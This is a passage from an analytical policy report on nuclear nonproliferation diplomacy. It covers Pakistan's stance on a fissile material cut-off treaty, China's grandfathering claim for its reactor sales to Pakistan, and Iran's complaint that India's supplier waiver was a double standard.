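Without the last row, Pakistan is not behind. India's enriched uranium is probably submarine fuel, at a much lower enrichment than weapons normally use, so its arsenal depends on plutonium, while Pakistan can use both materials. The physicists Mian and Nayyar, in *Playing the Nuclear Game*, an analysis from 2010, assumed that a simple weapon needs 5 kilograms of plutonium or 25 of highly enriched uranium. On that assumption Pakistan has enough for about 340 weapons and India for about 145. (The assumption must be too cautious, since India is thought to have 190 already.)

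Pakistan has also gained on India since the waiver. Mian and Nayyar put India's weapons plutonium at about 700 kilograms in 2009 and Pakistan's at about 100. Later estimates use revised methods, so they are not strictly comparable, but they put India's total at nearly the same level and Pakistan's at about six times its 2009 figure. They do not show the surge in India's stockpile that Pakistan predicted. Mian and Nayyar also expected India to have more, between 1,000 and 1,500 kilograms by 2020, partly because they expected a new breeder reactor, which can make weapons-grade plutonium, to be complete in 2011. India announced only in March 2024 that it had begun loading the reactor's fuel, according to IPFM's *Countries*.

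At the 10 kilograms per weapon that Mian and Nayyar thought might be enough, India's 11 tonnes of power-reactor plutonium would make more than a thousand bombs. India says the plutonium is for breeder fuel, so Kristensen and Korda class it as not directly available for weapons. But India has kept it away from inspectors, and a ban on future production would not cover it. This is the best argument for Pakistan's demand that the treaty cover existing stocks, but a poor argument against the waiver, because India had already separated almost seven tonnes by 2009 from fuel it had used in its own uninspected reactors.

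Akram said in 2011 that the waiver had increased the amount of bomb material India could produce, a claim that does not depend on the size of India's current stock. Mian and Nayyar calculated that with imported fuel for its civilian reactors, India could make up to 200 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year in its uninspected power reactors, if it could solve the practical problems of refuelling and reprocessing faster. At that rate it would double its present stock in under four years. Nothing in the public estimates suggests that India has done this, but they could omit such production, since IPFM attributes all of India's weapons-grade plutonium to two dedicated reactors near Mumbai.

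### What the waiver added

Pakistan's objection long predates the India deal. In the 1990s Pakistan delayed agreement on a negotiating mandate by insisting that the treaty cover existing stocks of bomb material. When it agreed to talks in 1998, under American pressure, Munir Akram, its ambassador in Geneva, said that it could not "agree to freeze inequality". Later Pakistani ambassadors made the same argument and cited India's waiver as a further reason to object.

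Pakistan also had other reasons to keep producing bomb material. It was moving from heavy uranium weapons to lighter plutonium ones, and in 2010 it was building two more plutonium reactors. Satellite images from late 2006 showed work on new reprocessing plants. A treaty would have shut these facilities soon after they opened. The army also wanted to offset India's larger conventional forces, and Mian and Nayyar point to the managers of the nuclear complex, who wanted to protect their investment and influence. Any one of these motives might have been enough to keep Pakistan producing.

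Zamir Akram said the vague Shannon mandate "could work" in the late 1990s, but that after the waiver Pakistan needed an explicit commitment on stocks. Some evidence supports this. In 1998 Pakistan's foreign minister reported that the country's scientists saw no harm in signing a cut-off treaty, because Pakistan had enough enriched material. In 2006 its ambassador in Washington said it would be happy to join a moratorium on production with India. But Pakistan accepted the Shannon mandate again in May 2009, when the waiver was already in force. Akram said his government had hoped Obama would restrain nuclear cooperation with India and had been disappointed by June. But his first warning came only six days after Pakistan accepted the mandate, and American policy can hardly have changed much in that time. The instruction to reopen the text in August suggests that someone in Islamabad had second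 thoughts.

Better evidence comes from an offer that Akram made in the 2011 interview. He said yes when asked whether Pakistan would enter negotiations, even on an ambiguous mandate, if it had a waiver like India's. His interviewers pointed out that such a waiver would do little about the gap in bomb material, since Pakistan had a much smaller civilian programme than India and probably no comparable shortage of uranium. Akram replied that the principle of equal treatment mattered more than the practical details. If he meant it, unequal treatment was keeping Pakistan out of the talks, and Pakistan would have dropped its condition about stocks in exchange for the equal deal it was seeking from Washington. *Pakistan's Conditions for an FMCT*, a letter to the magazine Arms Control Today, described the offer as a potentially important shift. However, the offer committed Pakistan to little, because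 no supplier was likely to take it up and Pakistan could have joined the talks without ever signing a treaty.

Even if Pakistan had lifted its block, there might have been no treaty. China and Iran had also objected in 2009, and China did not endorse the 2010 programme either. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had told President Clinton in 1999 that Israel would never sign. Akram pointed out that countries that had already stopped production could turn their moratoriums into a treaty outside the conference, where Pakistan could not veto it. They have not done so, perhaps because a treaty without India, Pakistan and China would restrict almost no country still producing bomb material.

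The waiver therefore probably had a limited effect. It hardened an existing position, gave Pakistan a grievance that other governments found difficult to dismiss, and may have prevented the conference from starting negotiations in 2010. Even without the waiver, it is unlikely that India, Pakistan, China and Israel would all have joined a treaty.

### The treaty in 2026

The treaty remains a proposal. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan rejects fissile material ban* (2024) reported that in October 2024 a Pakistani diplomat at the UN called a ban covering only future production a "non-starter". A year later, a General Assembly resolution urged the conference to adopt a programme of work, bearing in mind the one from 2009. Pakistan supported the resolution as a whole but voted against the paragraph containing this request, objecting that the 2009 programme had focused on the cut-off treaty.

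Pakistan took over the conference's rotating presidency on 17 August 2026 for the last term of the year's session, which made it responsible for negotiating the annual report, according to the Pakistani Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Pakistan assumes presidency of the United Nations Conference on Disarmament* (2026). The United States has complained in the conference that China is the only recognised nuclear-weapon state without a moratorium on producing bomb material, the Pakistani research centre CISS (2026) noted. India and Pakistan are both still making plutonium for weapons, and Pakistan is also making highly enriched uranium for them, according to IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026).

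## China's reactor sales to Pakistan and the claim that they were already agreed

While Pakistan was asking Washington for an exception like India's, it was buying reactors from China, which did not seek an exception for the sales. China has built all six of Pakistan's operating power reactors and is building a seventh. It agreed to sell at least the last three of these seven, and probably the last five, after it joined the NSG in 2004. Pakistan has never accepted full-scope safeguards, so the suppliers' 1992 rule should have prevented those sales. China maintains that they are exempt under grandfathering because it had committed to them before it joined. In 2005, members of the US Congress feared that an exception for India would lead China to make one for Pakistan, and these reactors are the main test of that prediction.

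### The seven reactors

The sales rest on a general agreement for peaceful nuclear cooperation. Patil (2015), an Indian analyst, dates it to 15 September 1986 and says it has no expiry date. World Politics Review's *China and Pakistan Renew Atomic Friendship* dates it to 1985. Huang (2023), in *China Constructs Nuclear Reactor in Pakistan*, dates the start of cooperation to 1987, which would fit an agreement signed in late 1986.

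China first promised Pakistan a reactor in 1989, but technical difficulties and international pressure delayed it, according to a summary of a British diplomatic file, *Page 292 from FCO 177-540* (2023). The two countries signed the contract for Chashma 1, in Punjab, in December 1991. IDSA's *China-Pakistan Nuclear Cooperation*, an Indian study of official Pakistani sources, notes that this contract already provided for a second plant of the same size. China had not yet joined the NPT and would not join the NSG for another twelve years, so no suppliers' rule barred the sale. It signed the contract for the second plant, Chashma 2, on 4 May 2004, shortly before the NSG admitted it.

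The disputed sales began with the Chashma 3 and 4 reactors. For some time there were only rumours and unconfirmed remarks by Pakistani officials. Then in March 2010 Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment saw the two reactors listed among a Chinese company's projects on a display panel at an industry exhibition in Beijing. Rediff reported that China confirmed on 29 April that the Chinese and Pakistani governments had signed a financing agreement. The Indian journalist Manish Chand, in *Why China struck n-deal with Pakistan 4 days after Indo-US deal*, cited unnamed sources for an earlier agreement on 15 October 2008 and a contract on 20 November.

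China then turned to selling Pakistan much larger reactors. By September 2010 its main nuclear company was in talks with Pakistan about a one-gigawatt plant, according to press reports in the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 21 September, 2010*. China went on to supply Karachi 2 and 3, the first exports of its new Hualong One design. According to World Nuclear News' *Agreement reached for Chashma unit 5*, the two countries' nuclear organisations agreed in November 2017 to build another Hualong One at Chashma and signed a $4.8 billion deal for it in June 2023. Chinese credit covers most of the cost.

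| Reactor | Gross capacity (megawatts) | Construction began | IAEA safeguards agreement signed | Began operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chashma 1 | 325 | 1993 | February 1993 | 2000 |
| Chashma 2 | 325 | 2005 | February 2007 | 2011 |
| Chashma 3 and 4 | 340 each | 2011 | April 2011 | 2016 and 2017 |
| Karachi 2 and 3 | 1,100 each | 2015 and 2016 | May 2017 | 2021 and 2022 |
| Chashma 5 | 1,200 | 2024 | September 2026 | due in September 2030 |

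Construction of Chashma 5 is well advanced. Pakistan's regulator licensed it on 26 December 2024, and workers poured the first concrete four days later. The IAEA's Board of Governors unanimously approved the safeguards agreement in March 2026, according to *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors approves safeguards agreement*, from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Pakistan and the agency signed it on 16 September, according to the Pakistan Observer editorial *Responsible nuclear state* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Dome installed at Pakistan's Chashma unit 5* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif attended a ceremony on 10 November marking the installation of the reactor building's inner dome, and that he said the work was ahead of schedule.

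China has supplied Pakistan with seven power reactors, including Chashma 5, but sources count them differently. Huang counted four before Chashma 5, which is right for the Chashma site but leaves out the two Chinese reactors at Karachi. (Karachi 1, which closed in 2021, was Canadian.) The IAEA's list of its agreements with Pakistan, *Pakistan, Islamic Republic of*, also includes a small Chinese research reactor from 1991. The six power reactors in operation supply about 17 per cent of Pakistan's electricity.

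All seven reactors are subject to inspection. Under the agreement for Karachi 2 and 3, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/920* (2017), Pakistan promises not to use the reactors, their fuel or any material they produce for weapons or any other military purpose, and it cannot end the agreement on its own. The agreements for the earlier reactors have nearly the same terms. None of the agreements covers the plants where Pakistan makes bomb material, so China has met the NPT's condition for exports, which requires safeguards on the supplied items, but not the NSG's stricter one. Because the reactors are new capacity and China supplies their fuel, they probably free little Pakistani uranium for weapons, and the main harm from the sales has been to the NSG's rule.

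### What China told the suppliers in 2004

On 18 May 2004, two weeks after China signed the Chashma 2 contract, the US House Committee on International Relations met to discuss whether China should join the NSG. The transcript, *Should China Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (2004), records that Tom Lantos, the committee's senior Democrat, accepted that grandfathering would cover the new contract. But he warned that China might present further sales to Pakistan as "follow on contracts". He wanted a written and exclusive description of what the contract covered before the group admitted China.

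John Wolf, the State Department official who testified, said that Washington would have preferred no such cooperation and was seeking "full information" on the contract, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Questions U.S. Support for China Joining Nuclear Group*. *Rewarding China's Proliferation* (Kapisthalam, 2004) reports that he also told the committee the United States had not yet seen the contract. The Bush administration still supported China's entry into the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

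The best account of what China disclosed when it joined the NSG comes from Hibbs, who spoke to people who were present. According to his *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (2011), China told the other members that it did not intend to sell Pakistan any power reactors beyond Chashma 1 and 2, and it listed the goods it had already committed to supply under its old agreement with Pakistan. Hibbs later told a reporter that the list contained no further power reactors, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *China, Pakistan Reach Nuke Agreement*. A 2010 editorial in The Hindu also referred to a Chinese declaration that limited grandfathering to equipment and fuel for the first two reactors.

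Neither China nor the NSG has published the declaration. IDSA pointed out that no member had confirmed such assurances in an open forum. Robert Blake, an American assistant secretary of state, came close to confirming them in March 2011, when he told reporters in Beijing that building Chashma 3 and 4 "would be inconsistent with those commitments" that China had made when it joined the NSG. He did not quote the commitments. It is also unclear whether China made a promise or only described its plans, which it could change without breaking its word. Hibbs writes both that China "agreed not to export" more reactors and that it said it had no intention of doing so.

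The list is harder for China to explain, because grandfathering covers only what a country had agreed to before it joined, not what it planned to do later. If China gave the group a full list of its existing commitments and left out Chashma 3 and 4, it probably had no commitment in 2004 to build them.

### The 2003 agreement

In September 2010 a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, Jiang Yu, justified Chashma 3 and 4 by citing a nuclear power agreement that China and Pakistan made in 2003, according to the Pakistan Press Foundation's *Beijing confirms plan for 2 N-reactors*. Other reports from that year traced the sale to earlier agreements. World Politics Review cited the accord from the 1980s, while Business Standard's *China Pakistan nuclear deal likely but no parity with India* cited that accord and another from 2001.

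The document China relied on matters because grandfathering can be read in two ways. It may protect only a particular sale that buyer and seller had already settled, or it may protect anything a country supplies under a general agreement it made before joining. The NSG's guidelines exempt a new member's earlier "agreements" without specifying which kind, so the broader reading is at least possible.

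The safeguards agreements fit the broad reading, but their wording is probably just standard drafting. The preambles of the agreements for Chashma 1 (the IAEA's *INFCIRC/418* (1993)), Chashma 2 (the IAEA's *INFCIRC/705* (2007)), Chashma 3 and 4 (the IAEA's *INFCIRC/816* (2011)) and the two Karachi reactors all describe the sale as an arrangement under the general cooperation agreement. The 1993 agreement used the same wording long before anyone in the NSG was arguing about Chinese reactors.

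However, the general agreement never expires. If it exempts every sale made under it, joining the NSG placed no limit on China's reactor sales to Pakistan, its most controversial nuclear trade. The other members would then have had little reason to ask in 2004 what China still planned to deliver, and China would have gained nothing by signing the Chashma 2 contract just before it joined. The timing suggests that China, too, believed then that only existing contracts were exempt.

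On the narrow reading, China's claim holds only if the 2003 agreement contained a commitment to two more reactors. Neither government has released the text. Hibbs said in 2013 that, as of 2012, China had given the NSG no evidence to support its claim. If Chand's sources were right, the contract for Chashma 3 and 4 dates from November 2008, more than four years after China joined the NSG. Pakistani sources date the Chashma 2 contract to late 2003 or early 2004, so the agreement Jiang cited may have mainly concerned that reactor.

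Other NSG members had better grounds for accepting Chashma 2 than for accepting a third or fourth reactor. Chashma 2 had a signed contract, the 1991 contract had provided for it, and China had told the group about it. When the NSG met in June 2010, members pointed out that China had not mentioned a third or fourth reactor when it joined, according to the Centre for Air Power Studies' *Sino-Pak Nexus and India's Concerns* (2010).

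The claim is much weaker for the later reactors. Even a firm commitment in 2003 to two more 300-megawatt units at Chashma would not cover reactors more than three times as large at Karachi. Jiang herself said she did not know about the talks on a bigger plant. The two countries' nuclear organisations signed their cooperation agreement for Chashma 5 thirteen years after China joined the NSG. Patil writes that China nonetheless used the grandfathering argument for Karachi, and Huang reported in 2023 that China still claimed its exports to Pakistan were exempt. The claim holds for these three reactors only if the general agreement from the 1980s exempts everything China ever sells to Pakistan.

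### Why nobody stopped the sales

The other suppliers had no means of stopping China. The NSG's guidelines were non-binding, and members could not even declare that China had broken them without a consensus that included China. Patil notes that members never agreed on whether grandfathering covered the sales. This left China free to act on its own interpretation.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group first discussed Chashma 3 and 4 at its annual meeting in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 2010. Several governments, including the United States, asked China to clarify its plans. Chinese officials replied only that all their exports would follow the group's guidelines, and many attendees took this to mean that China considered the new reactors exempt. Hibbs writes that the other 45 members had no common response. Publicly, the group referred only to the "value of ongoing consultation and transparency".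 Business Standard reported that Western diplomats and Indian officials thought the major powers had more or less agreed to ignore the sale.

American officials continued to object, but mildly. In September 2010 Thomas D'Agostino, the under secretary for nuclear security, declined to discuss the specifics and promised to use the tools available in the NSG, according to Reuters' *Atomic body should address China-Pakistan deal* (2010). The United States asked China to give the NSG the scope and details of its planned cooperation with Pakistan. China had not done so by late March 2011, according to Horner's *Chinese-Pakistani Reactor Deal Moves Ahead*.

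By then the United States had helped the sale at the IAEA, whose Board of Governors approved safeguards for Chashma 3 and 4 on 8 March 2011. Eco-Business' *IAEA nod to China, Pak pact for two new nuclear reactors* reported that the vote was unanimous, although India was a member of the board. A State Department official told Horner that Washington supported the safeguards agreement because inspections gave greater assurance that Pakistan would not divert civilian material, and that the NSG was the right place to discuss objections to the sale itself.

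The US position was consistent, since inspected reactors are safer than uninspected ones, but it gave up what may have been the only legal obstacle to the sale. China could ignore the NSG, but as an NPT member it could not export the reactors without safeguards, which the IAEA board had to approve. To block the sale there, the United States would have had to vote against inspections, which it generally wanted more countries to accept. It would also have had trouble explaining why inspecting only the civilian part of a nuclear programme was good enough for India but not for Pakistan.

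The NSG discussed the reactor sales again in June 2011, at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. The United States and European countries expressed concern and asked for more information. According to a diplomat who attended, whose account was published by Dawn, China answered briefly that its pre-2004 agreement covered Chashma 3 and 4 and that it did not need to go further. The group's public statement did not mention the reactors. The same diplomat suggested a compromise in which China would declare these two reactors to be the last, and called this "possibly a price worth paying". China made no such declaration that other governments could hold it to, and work on Karachi 2 began in 2015.

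Hibbs thought quiet acceptance was the worst response, and warned that a policy of "don't ask, don't tell" would further damage the NSG's credibility. He also thought the United States might be able to put pressure on China outside the group, through the two countries' nuclear cooperation agreement, which was due for renewal in 2015. But according to the Washington Free Beacon, the Obama administration had avoided a public dispute over Chinese nuclear cooperation with Pakistan because it did not want to disrupt covert operations against terrorists in the region. Blake did criticise the sale in public, so this cannot be the whole explanation, but it helps to explain why such criticism was rare and had no consequences.

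### Why China never asked for a waiver

The United States and other governments said China should at least seek a waiver for Pakistan like the one India had received. NTI notes that China did not bring the Chashma deal before the NSG or ask for any exemption. A European diplomat told Horner that he would be very interested in the Chinese arguments but did not expect China to request a waiver.

Applying for a waiver would have undermined China's claim that the sale was grandfathered, since a grandfathered sale needs no waiver. If the NSG refused, China would have had to cancel the sale or openly defy the group. Refusal was likely, because every member had a veto and the Khan network had come to light only a few years earlier. K. Subrahmanyam, who had advised the Indian government on India's nuclear agreement, told Chand that a deal for Pakistan would be hard to get through the NSG. India's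 waiver had taken three years and heavy American pressure, and China had no comparable record of winning such votes.

A waiver would probably also have come with conditions. At a conference in March 2011, Dutch official Henk Cor van der Kwast suggested that China might declare commitments like India's if the sale went ahead, though he later added that he did not think China would seek an exemption. Pakistan later rejected stricter terms than India's when Americans proposed them, and China had no reason to negotiate terms for a sale it could make without them.

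China also needed less from the NSG than the United States had. The United States wanted to open India to suppliers in general, most of which would not sell without the group's permission, while China only wanted to make its own sales. A waiver for Pakistan would have let French, Russian and American companies compete with Chinese ones, although Pakistan could hardly have paid for their reactors.

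China's approach worked less well for Pakistan, which got reactors but not the equal status with India it had been demanding. Pakistan still depends on China as its only supplier, and most other suppliers have never accepted China's legal argument that the sales were already agreed.

### Whether the waiver caused the sales

The timing fits a precedent effect. According to Chand, China and Pakistan agreed on Chashma 3 and 4 less than six weeks after the India waiver and four days after India and the United States signed their agreement. Patil dates the general agreement on the two reactors to 2009, also after the waiver. Public confirmation came in spring 2010, when the United States was refusing Pakistan an agreement like India's.

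However, governments do not normally plan two power reactors in six weeks. China and Pakistan must have begun preparing earlier, though perhaps only after the India deal was announced in July 2005. The waiver might therefore have affected only the timing of their agreement.

During the 2008 debate over India's waiver, China told the NSG that it favoured an exemption based on the principle of "non-discrimination", according to Hibbs. Chand called this a euphemism for a similar deal for Pakistan, and reported that China had tried and failed to block the waiver at the last minute. But China did not make its consent conditional on equal treatment for Pakistan, and it did not cite India when it later defended the sales. Its call for non-discrimination shows that it saw the parallel, but not that the sales depended on the waiver.

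Hibbs thought the waiver had changed China's behaviour, and wrote that for China and Pakistan "the US-India deal was a game changer". He noted that by 2010 the United States, Russia and France were all preparing to export reactors to India, and China was preparing to export them to Pakistan, which is also outside the NPT. The best support for his view is his account of 2004. If China told the NSG then that it planned no more reactor sales to Pakistan, and agreed to sell two more after the waiver, something must have changed its mind, and the American decision to make an exception for its own partner is an obvious possible reason.

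Pakistan's power shortage had also become severe, and China's nuclear industry had grown and wanted to sell abroad. In 2017 the state nuclear company described the Hualong One as a driving force in the country's "going global" strategy, according to NS Energy's *China's CNNC to build fifth reactor unit at Chashma power plant* (2017). Srikanth Kondapalli, a China specialist at Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi, told Chand that China wanted a share of a lucrative market. He also thought China wanted to counterbalance India and to show that it could rework international rules for a friend, as the United States had done. Of these motives, only the last depends on the India deal.

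By then China had been helping Pakistan's nuclear programme for more than twenty years, often against American objections. Kan recounts in *China's Nuclear Technology Sales To Pakistan* that the United States considered sanctions in 1996 over Chinese technology transfers to that programme. The Washington Free Beacon reported that during the 1990s the company that builds the Chashma reactors sold Pakistan thousands of ring magnets, which Pakistan used in centrifuges to make highly enriched uranium for weapons. Having taken such risks for Pakistan, China did not need an American example before selling it inspected power reactors.

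Lantos's warning in May 2004 is also evidence against a precedent effect. Fourteen months before anyone announced a deal with India, he expected China to look for ways to sell Pakistan more reactors. He reasoned that China would want to sell them and would have a convenient legal argument, and China later used almost exactly that argument.

The pace of sales increased after the waiver. China agreed to supply two reactors with a total capacity of 650 megawatts in the two decades before it, and apparently five with a total of about 4,100 megawatts in the fifteen years after. Much of this growth comes from the size of the newer reactors, which China could not have offered in the 1990s, and from Chinese loans, without which Pakistan could not have bought them.

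If China agreed in 2003 to build Chashma 3 and 4, as it claims, it made that decision before the India deal existed, and the waiver cannot have caused the sale. If the claim is false, the waiver may still have served as a precedent, but China was also willing to make a doubtful legal argument to complete the sale. It could have made the same argument without the waiver, and the other members would have been as unable to stop it as they had been to stop Russia's fuel sales to India.

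The waiver did make objections harder to sustain, because the United States was asking China to respect a rule from which it had just obtained an exemption for its own partner. The Carnegie Endowment's *United States should pressure China to stop nuclear sale to Pakistan* (2010) noted that some observers at the time thought this made it harder for Washington to resist the sale credibly. Ashley Tellis, whose paper it announced, disagreed and urged the United States to press China to reverse course. He argued that the two deals were fundamentally different, partly because governments had debated the terms of the Indian one in public. The distinction is good, since the United States had asked for permission and China had not, but it concerns procedure and did not answer the complaint that powerful countries were making exceptions for their friends.

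The waiver probably made the sale of Chashma 3 and 4 diplomatically easier and may have brought the agreement forward, but China would most likely have sold the reactors anyway. It had the motives and the legal argument before 2005, and no one could have stopped it. The waiver's diplomatic effect is also difficult to measure, because American officials had other reasons to avoid a quarrel with China and Pakistan. For Karachi and Chashma 5, China's own success in 2011 was a more direct precedent than the India waiver, because the other suppliers had responded to the sale of two small reactors only with requests for information.

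The case that the India deal caused the sale would be much stronger if the text of the 2003 agreement contained no commitment to Chashma 3 and 4 and records showed that China began planning the two reactors only after July 2005.

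## Iran's charge of a double standard

Iran objected to the India deal as a member of the NPT, unlike Pakistan, which was outside the treaty and wanted the same terms as India. Iran signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature in 1968. Its agreement to let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear material entered into force on 15 May 1974, three days before India's first nuclear test. When Bush and Singh announced their plan in July 2005, Western governments were pressing Iran to give up uranium enrichment permanently. Critics of the India deal had predicted that treaty members would feel cheated, and Iran soon claimed that it had been cheated.

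### The complaint

Soon after Washington's agreement with India, Iranian foreign ministry spokesman Hamid Reza Asefi told reporters that American policy was "a form of double standards". According to The Jerusalem Post, he said the United States had made a contract with "a country that was not a member" of the NPT while it treated Iran badly.

Ali Asghar Soltanieh, Iran's representative to the IAEA, repeated the charge in August 2008, the day after the agency's board approved an inspection plan for India. He expressed "grave concern regarding the double standards used by the United States", according to Dawn's *Iran criticises US over India deal* (2008). He said that Iran faced restrictions and could not get nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Both men accused the United States but did not criticize India. India was a valuable customer for Iran, which was India's second-largest supplier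 of crude oil in 2008–09, according to Sidhu's *The United States, India and Iran* (2016).

Iran's argument rests on the right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Iran takes to include enrichment. The Security Council was punishing Iran for enriching uranium, although Iran had renounced nuclear weapons and opened its nuclear industry to inspectors. Meanwhile, the United States was offering reactors and fuel to India, which had refused to join the treaty, built bombs and kept inspectors out of part of its nuclear industry.

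Soltanieh also said the deal violated the letter and the spirit of the NPT. He was probably wrong about the letter, since India's imports would be under safeguards. He had a better case on the spirit, because the treaty's members had endorsed the full-scope safeguards rule in 1995 and the United States now wanted to waive it for a country with nuclear weapons.

But Iran overstated its exclusion from nuclear trade. Russia was completing a power reactor for it at Bushehr and had begun delivering the fuel in December 2007. In June 2006 the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany had offered to help Iran build more power reactors if it suspended enrichment. India and Iran could therefore both have foreign reactors, but Iran had to stop enriching uranium in a plant that inspectors regularly visited, while India could go on enriching it in a plant closed to them.

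### Iran's breach of its safeguards agreement

The usual reply is that Iran had broken its obligations and India had not. Iran's safeguards agreement required it to declare all its nuclear material. In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, and IAEA inspectors then found that it had concealed nuclear work for about 18 years. It had imported uranium from China without reporting it, tested centrifuges with undeclared uranium and separated a small amount of plutonium. In September 2005 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance. Ten years later the agency concluded that Iran had also run a coordinated programme relevant to developing a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003.

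India had never promised to declare all its nuclear material. Its agreements with the IAEA covered particular facilities, and the agency did not accuse it of violating them. The main blemish on its record is the 1974 test, which used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied. India called the test a peaceful explosion, but Canada considered it a betrayal and ended nuclear cooperation. Because India had not signed the Nonproliferation Treaty, no treaty body could find it in breach.

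Other members' experience supports the legal reply. Japan, Brazil, Germany and the Netherlands all enrich uranium under inspection, and the Security Council has never punished them for it. The Council punished Iran for enriching after years of concealment, which made its stated purpose hard to believe.

South Korea would have been a better comparison for Iran than India, because South Korea and Iran had accepted the same duties under the treaty and India had never joined it. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny quantity of uranium, some of it almost to weapons grade. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not declare South Korea in non-compliance or report it to the Security Council. The board had grounds for leniency, since South Korea cooperated quickly and its experiments were much smaller than Iran's.

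### Whether staying out was the better bargain

The legal reply shows that the IAEA applied the law consistently to each country, but Iran was also complaining about the incentives that the law creates. If India escaped punishment because it had never accepted the rules, a country does better by refusing to accept them. An NPT member that conceals enrichment work faces sanctions, while a country outside the treaty can build an arsenal without breaking any promise and, after the waiver, could hope for nuclear trade as well.

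The reply is correct about India's position after 2008, but it omits the more than thirty years India spent largely cut off from foreign reactors and fuel. India was short of uranium by the time the United States offered help. It received the exception partly because Washington wanted it as a partner, and Pakistan, which also stayed out of the Nonproliferation Treaty, never got one. A government deciding whether to join the treaty could not have counted on India's outcome.

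Few countries can still choose, as India did, to stay out of the NPT, because nearly all have already joined. A discontented government would instead have to withdraw, which Article X allows on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised the country's supreme interests. That country would have used its membership to obtain technology and would leave under suspicion of wanting a bomb. It would then need the consent of every member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to receive the exception India received.

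The reply is therefore stronger as a complaint about fairness than as advice. It could make members less willing to accept new duties, such as wider inspections, because each new duty is another one they can be accused of breaking. Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2006, but it did so in retaliation for the IAEA board's vote to report it to the Security Council, not because of anything the United States had given India.

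### India's votes against Iran

India voted for that decision and for the finding of non-compliance that preceded it. The IAEA's board adopted the finding on 24 September 2005 by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. Most other developing countries on the board abstained. India then explained that it did not agree that Iran was non-compliant, and had wanted to keep the matter at the IAEA and gain time for diplomacy. On 4 February 2006 the board voted by 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council.

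Critics in India said that the government had traded its votes against Iran for the nuclear deal, and statements by several American officials supported the charge. Before the first vote, the congressman Tom Lantos warned that India would suffer heavily for ignoring American concerns about Iran. In January 2006 the US ambassador in New Delhi, David Mulford, told an Indian news agency that the deal would die in Congress if India did not vote against Iran. The State Department described this as his personal view. Stephen Rademaker, a senior State Department official at the time of both votes, said in New Delhi in 2007 that the votes had been "coerced". The American law that permitted the deal also called for India's full participation in efforts to isolate and, if necessary, sanction Iran, though Bush said he would treat such passages as advisory.

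The Indian government denied that it had made a trade, and it had other reasons to oppose an Iranian bomb. Sidhu notes that Iran's missiles, with ranges of 2,000 kilometres or more, could reach New Delhi and most of India's industrial heartland. Iran had also reportedly received nuclear help from Pakistan, and India wanted the IAEA to investigate that connection. Iran tried to link energy deals to India's votes, so India was under pressure from both Iran and the United States.

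India's later record fits mixed motives. It voted against Iran again in 2009, 2011 and 2012, after it obtained the waiver. By then it wanted to join the NSG, and Sidhu thought its chances might depend on being seen to help curb proliferation by countries like Iran. But India was reluctant to follow the sanctions that the United States and Europe imposed on their own authority. In June 2022, when the board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites, India abstained. American pressure probably decided India's first two votes, before the waiver, since India disputed the finding it voted for.

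These votes made it harder for Iran to present the dispute as one between the West and developing countries, which India had long helped to lead. They also gave Iran a more striking example of unequal treatment than the deal itself. India, which had nuclear weapons and uninspected reactors, helped to condemn Iran for hiding nuclear work while seeking an exemption from the United States, the government that most wanted Iran condemned. But American pressure on India doesn't change whether Iran broke its safeguards agreement, and the resolutions would have passed by 21 votes to 1 and 26 to 3 even if India had abstained both times.

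### Effects on sanctions and on Iran's programme

Einhorn told the US Senate in 2006 that the India deal would give Iranian officials a better argument. Security Council votes are a good test of whether that argument persuaded anyone, because the Council considered Iran repeatedly before and after the waiver of 6 September 2008.

| Date | Security Council decision on Iran | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| July 2006 | Demanded that Iran suspend enrichment | 14 to 1 |
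| December 2006 | Imposed the first sanctions | 15 to 0 |
| March 2007 | Widened the sanctions | 15 to 0 |
| March 2008 | Widened them again | 14 to 0, 1 abstention |
| 27 September 2008 | Repeated its demands without new sanctions | 15 to 0 |
| June 2010 | Imposed much broader sanctions | 12 to 2, 1 abstention |

Three weeks after the waiver, the Council voted unanimously against Iran. Even Indonesia, which had abstained in March, supported the resolution. Brazil and Turkey voted against sanctions in 2010, but they had a more immediate reason than the waiver. A few weeks earlier they had persuaded Iran to agree to send some of its enriched uranium abroad, and they thought sanctions would wreck the arrangement. Russia and China did the most to soften the sanctions over the years. Both had commercial interests in Iran, and both had joined the consensus to exempt India, so neither was well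 placed to use the exemption as an argument.

The effect on Iran's own programme is just as hard to find. In August 2005, three weeks after Bush and Singh announced their plan, Iran resumed converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges enrich. But Iran had told European governments that spring that it intended to restart the work, and had only postponed it while they prepared an offer. It resumed enrichment in early 2006 as its dispute with the IAEA's board escalated. By September 2008 it had more than 3,000 centrifuges running at Natanz, and it had installed most of them before the suppliers approved the waiver.

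Iran's later decisions also had more immediate causes. It began enriching to 20 per cent in February 2010 after talks failed on fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. In 2015 it agreed with the United States and five other powers on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), accepting strict limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. India's exemption was still in force, so resentment of it did not prevent a settlement. Iran kept to the limits until 2019, a year after President Trump withdrew from the agreement and restored American sanctions. It began enriching to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, in April 2021, shortly after sabotage at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

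The India deal may have made it harder for Iranian politicians to defend concessions at home, as Einhorn expected. But Iran already wanted to enrich uranium before the deal, expanded enrichment when negotiations failed and reduced it when it received a good enough offer.

### How Israel replaced India in the argument

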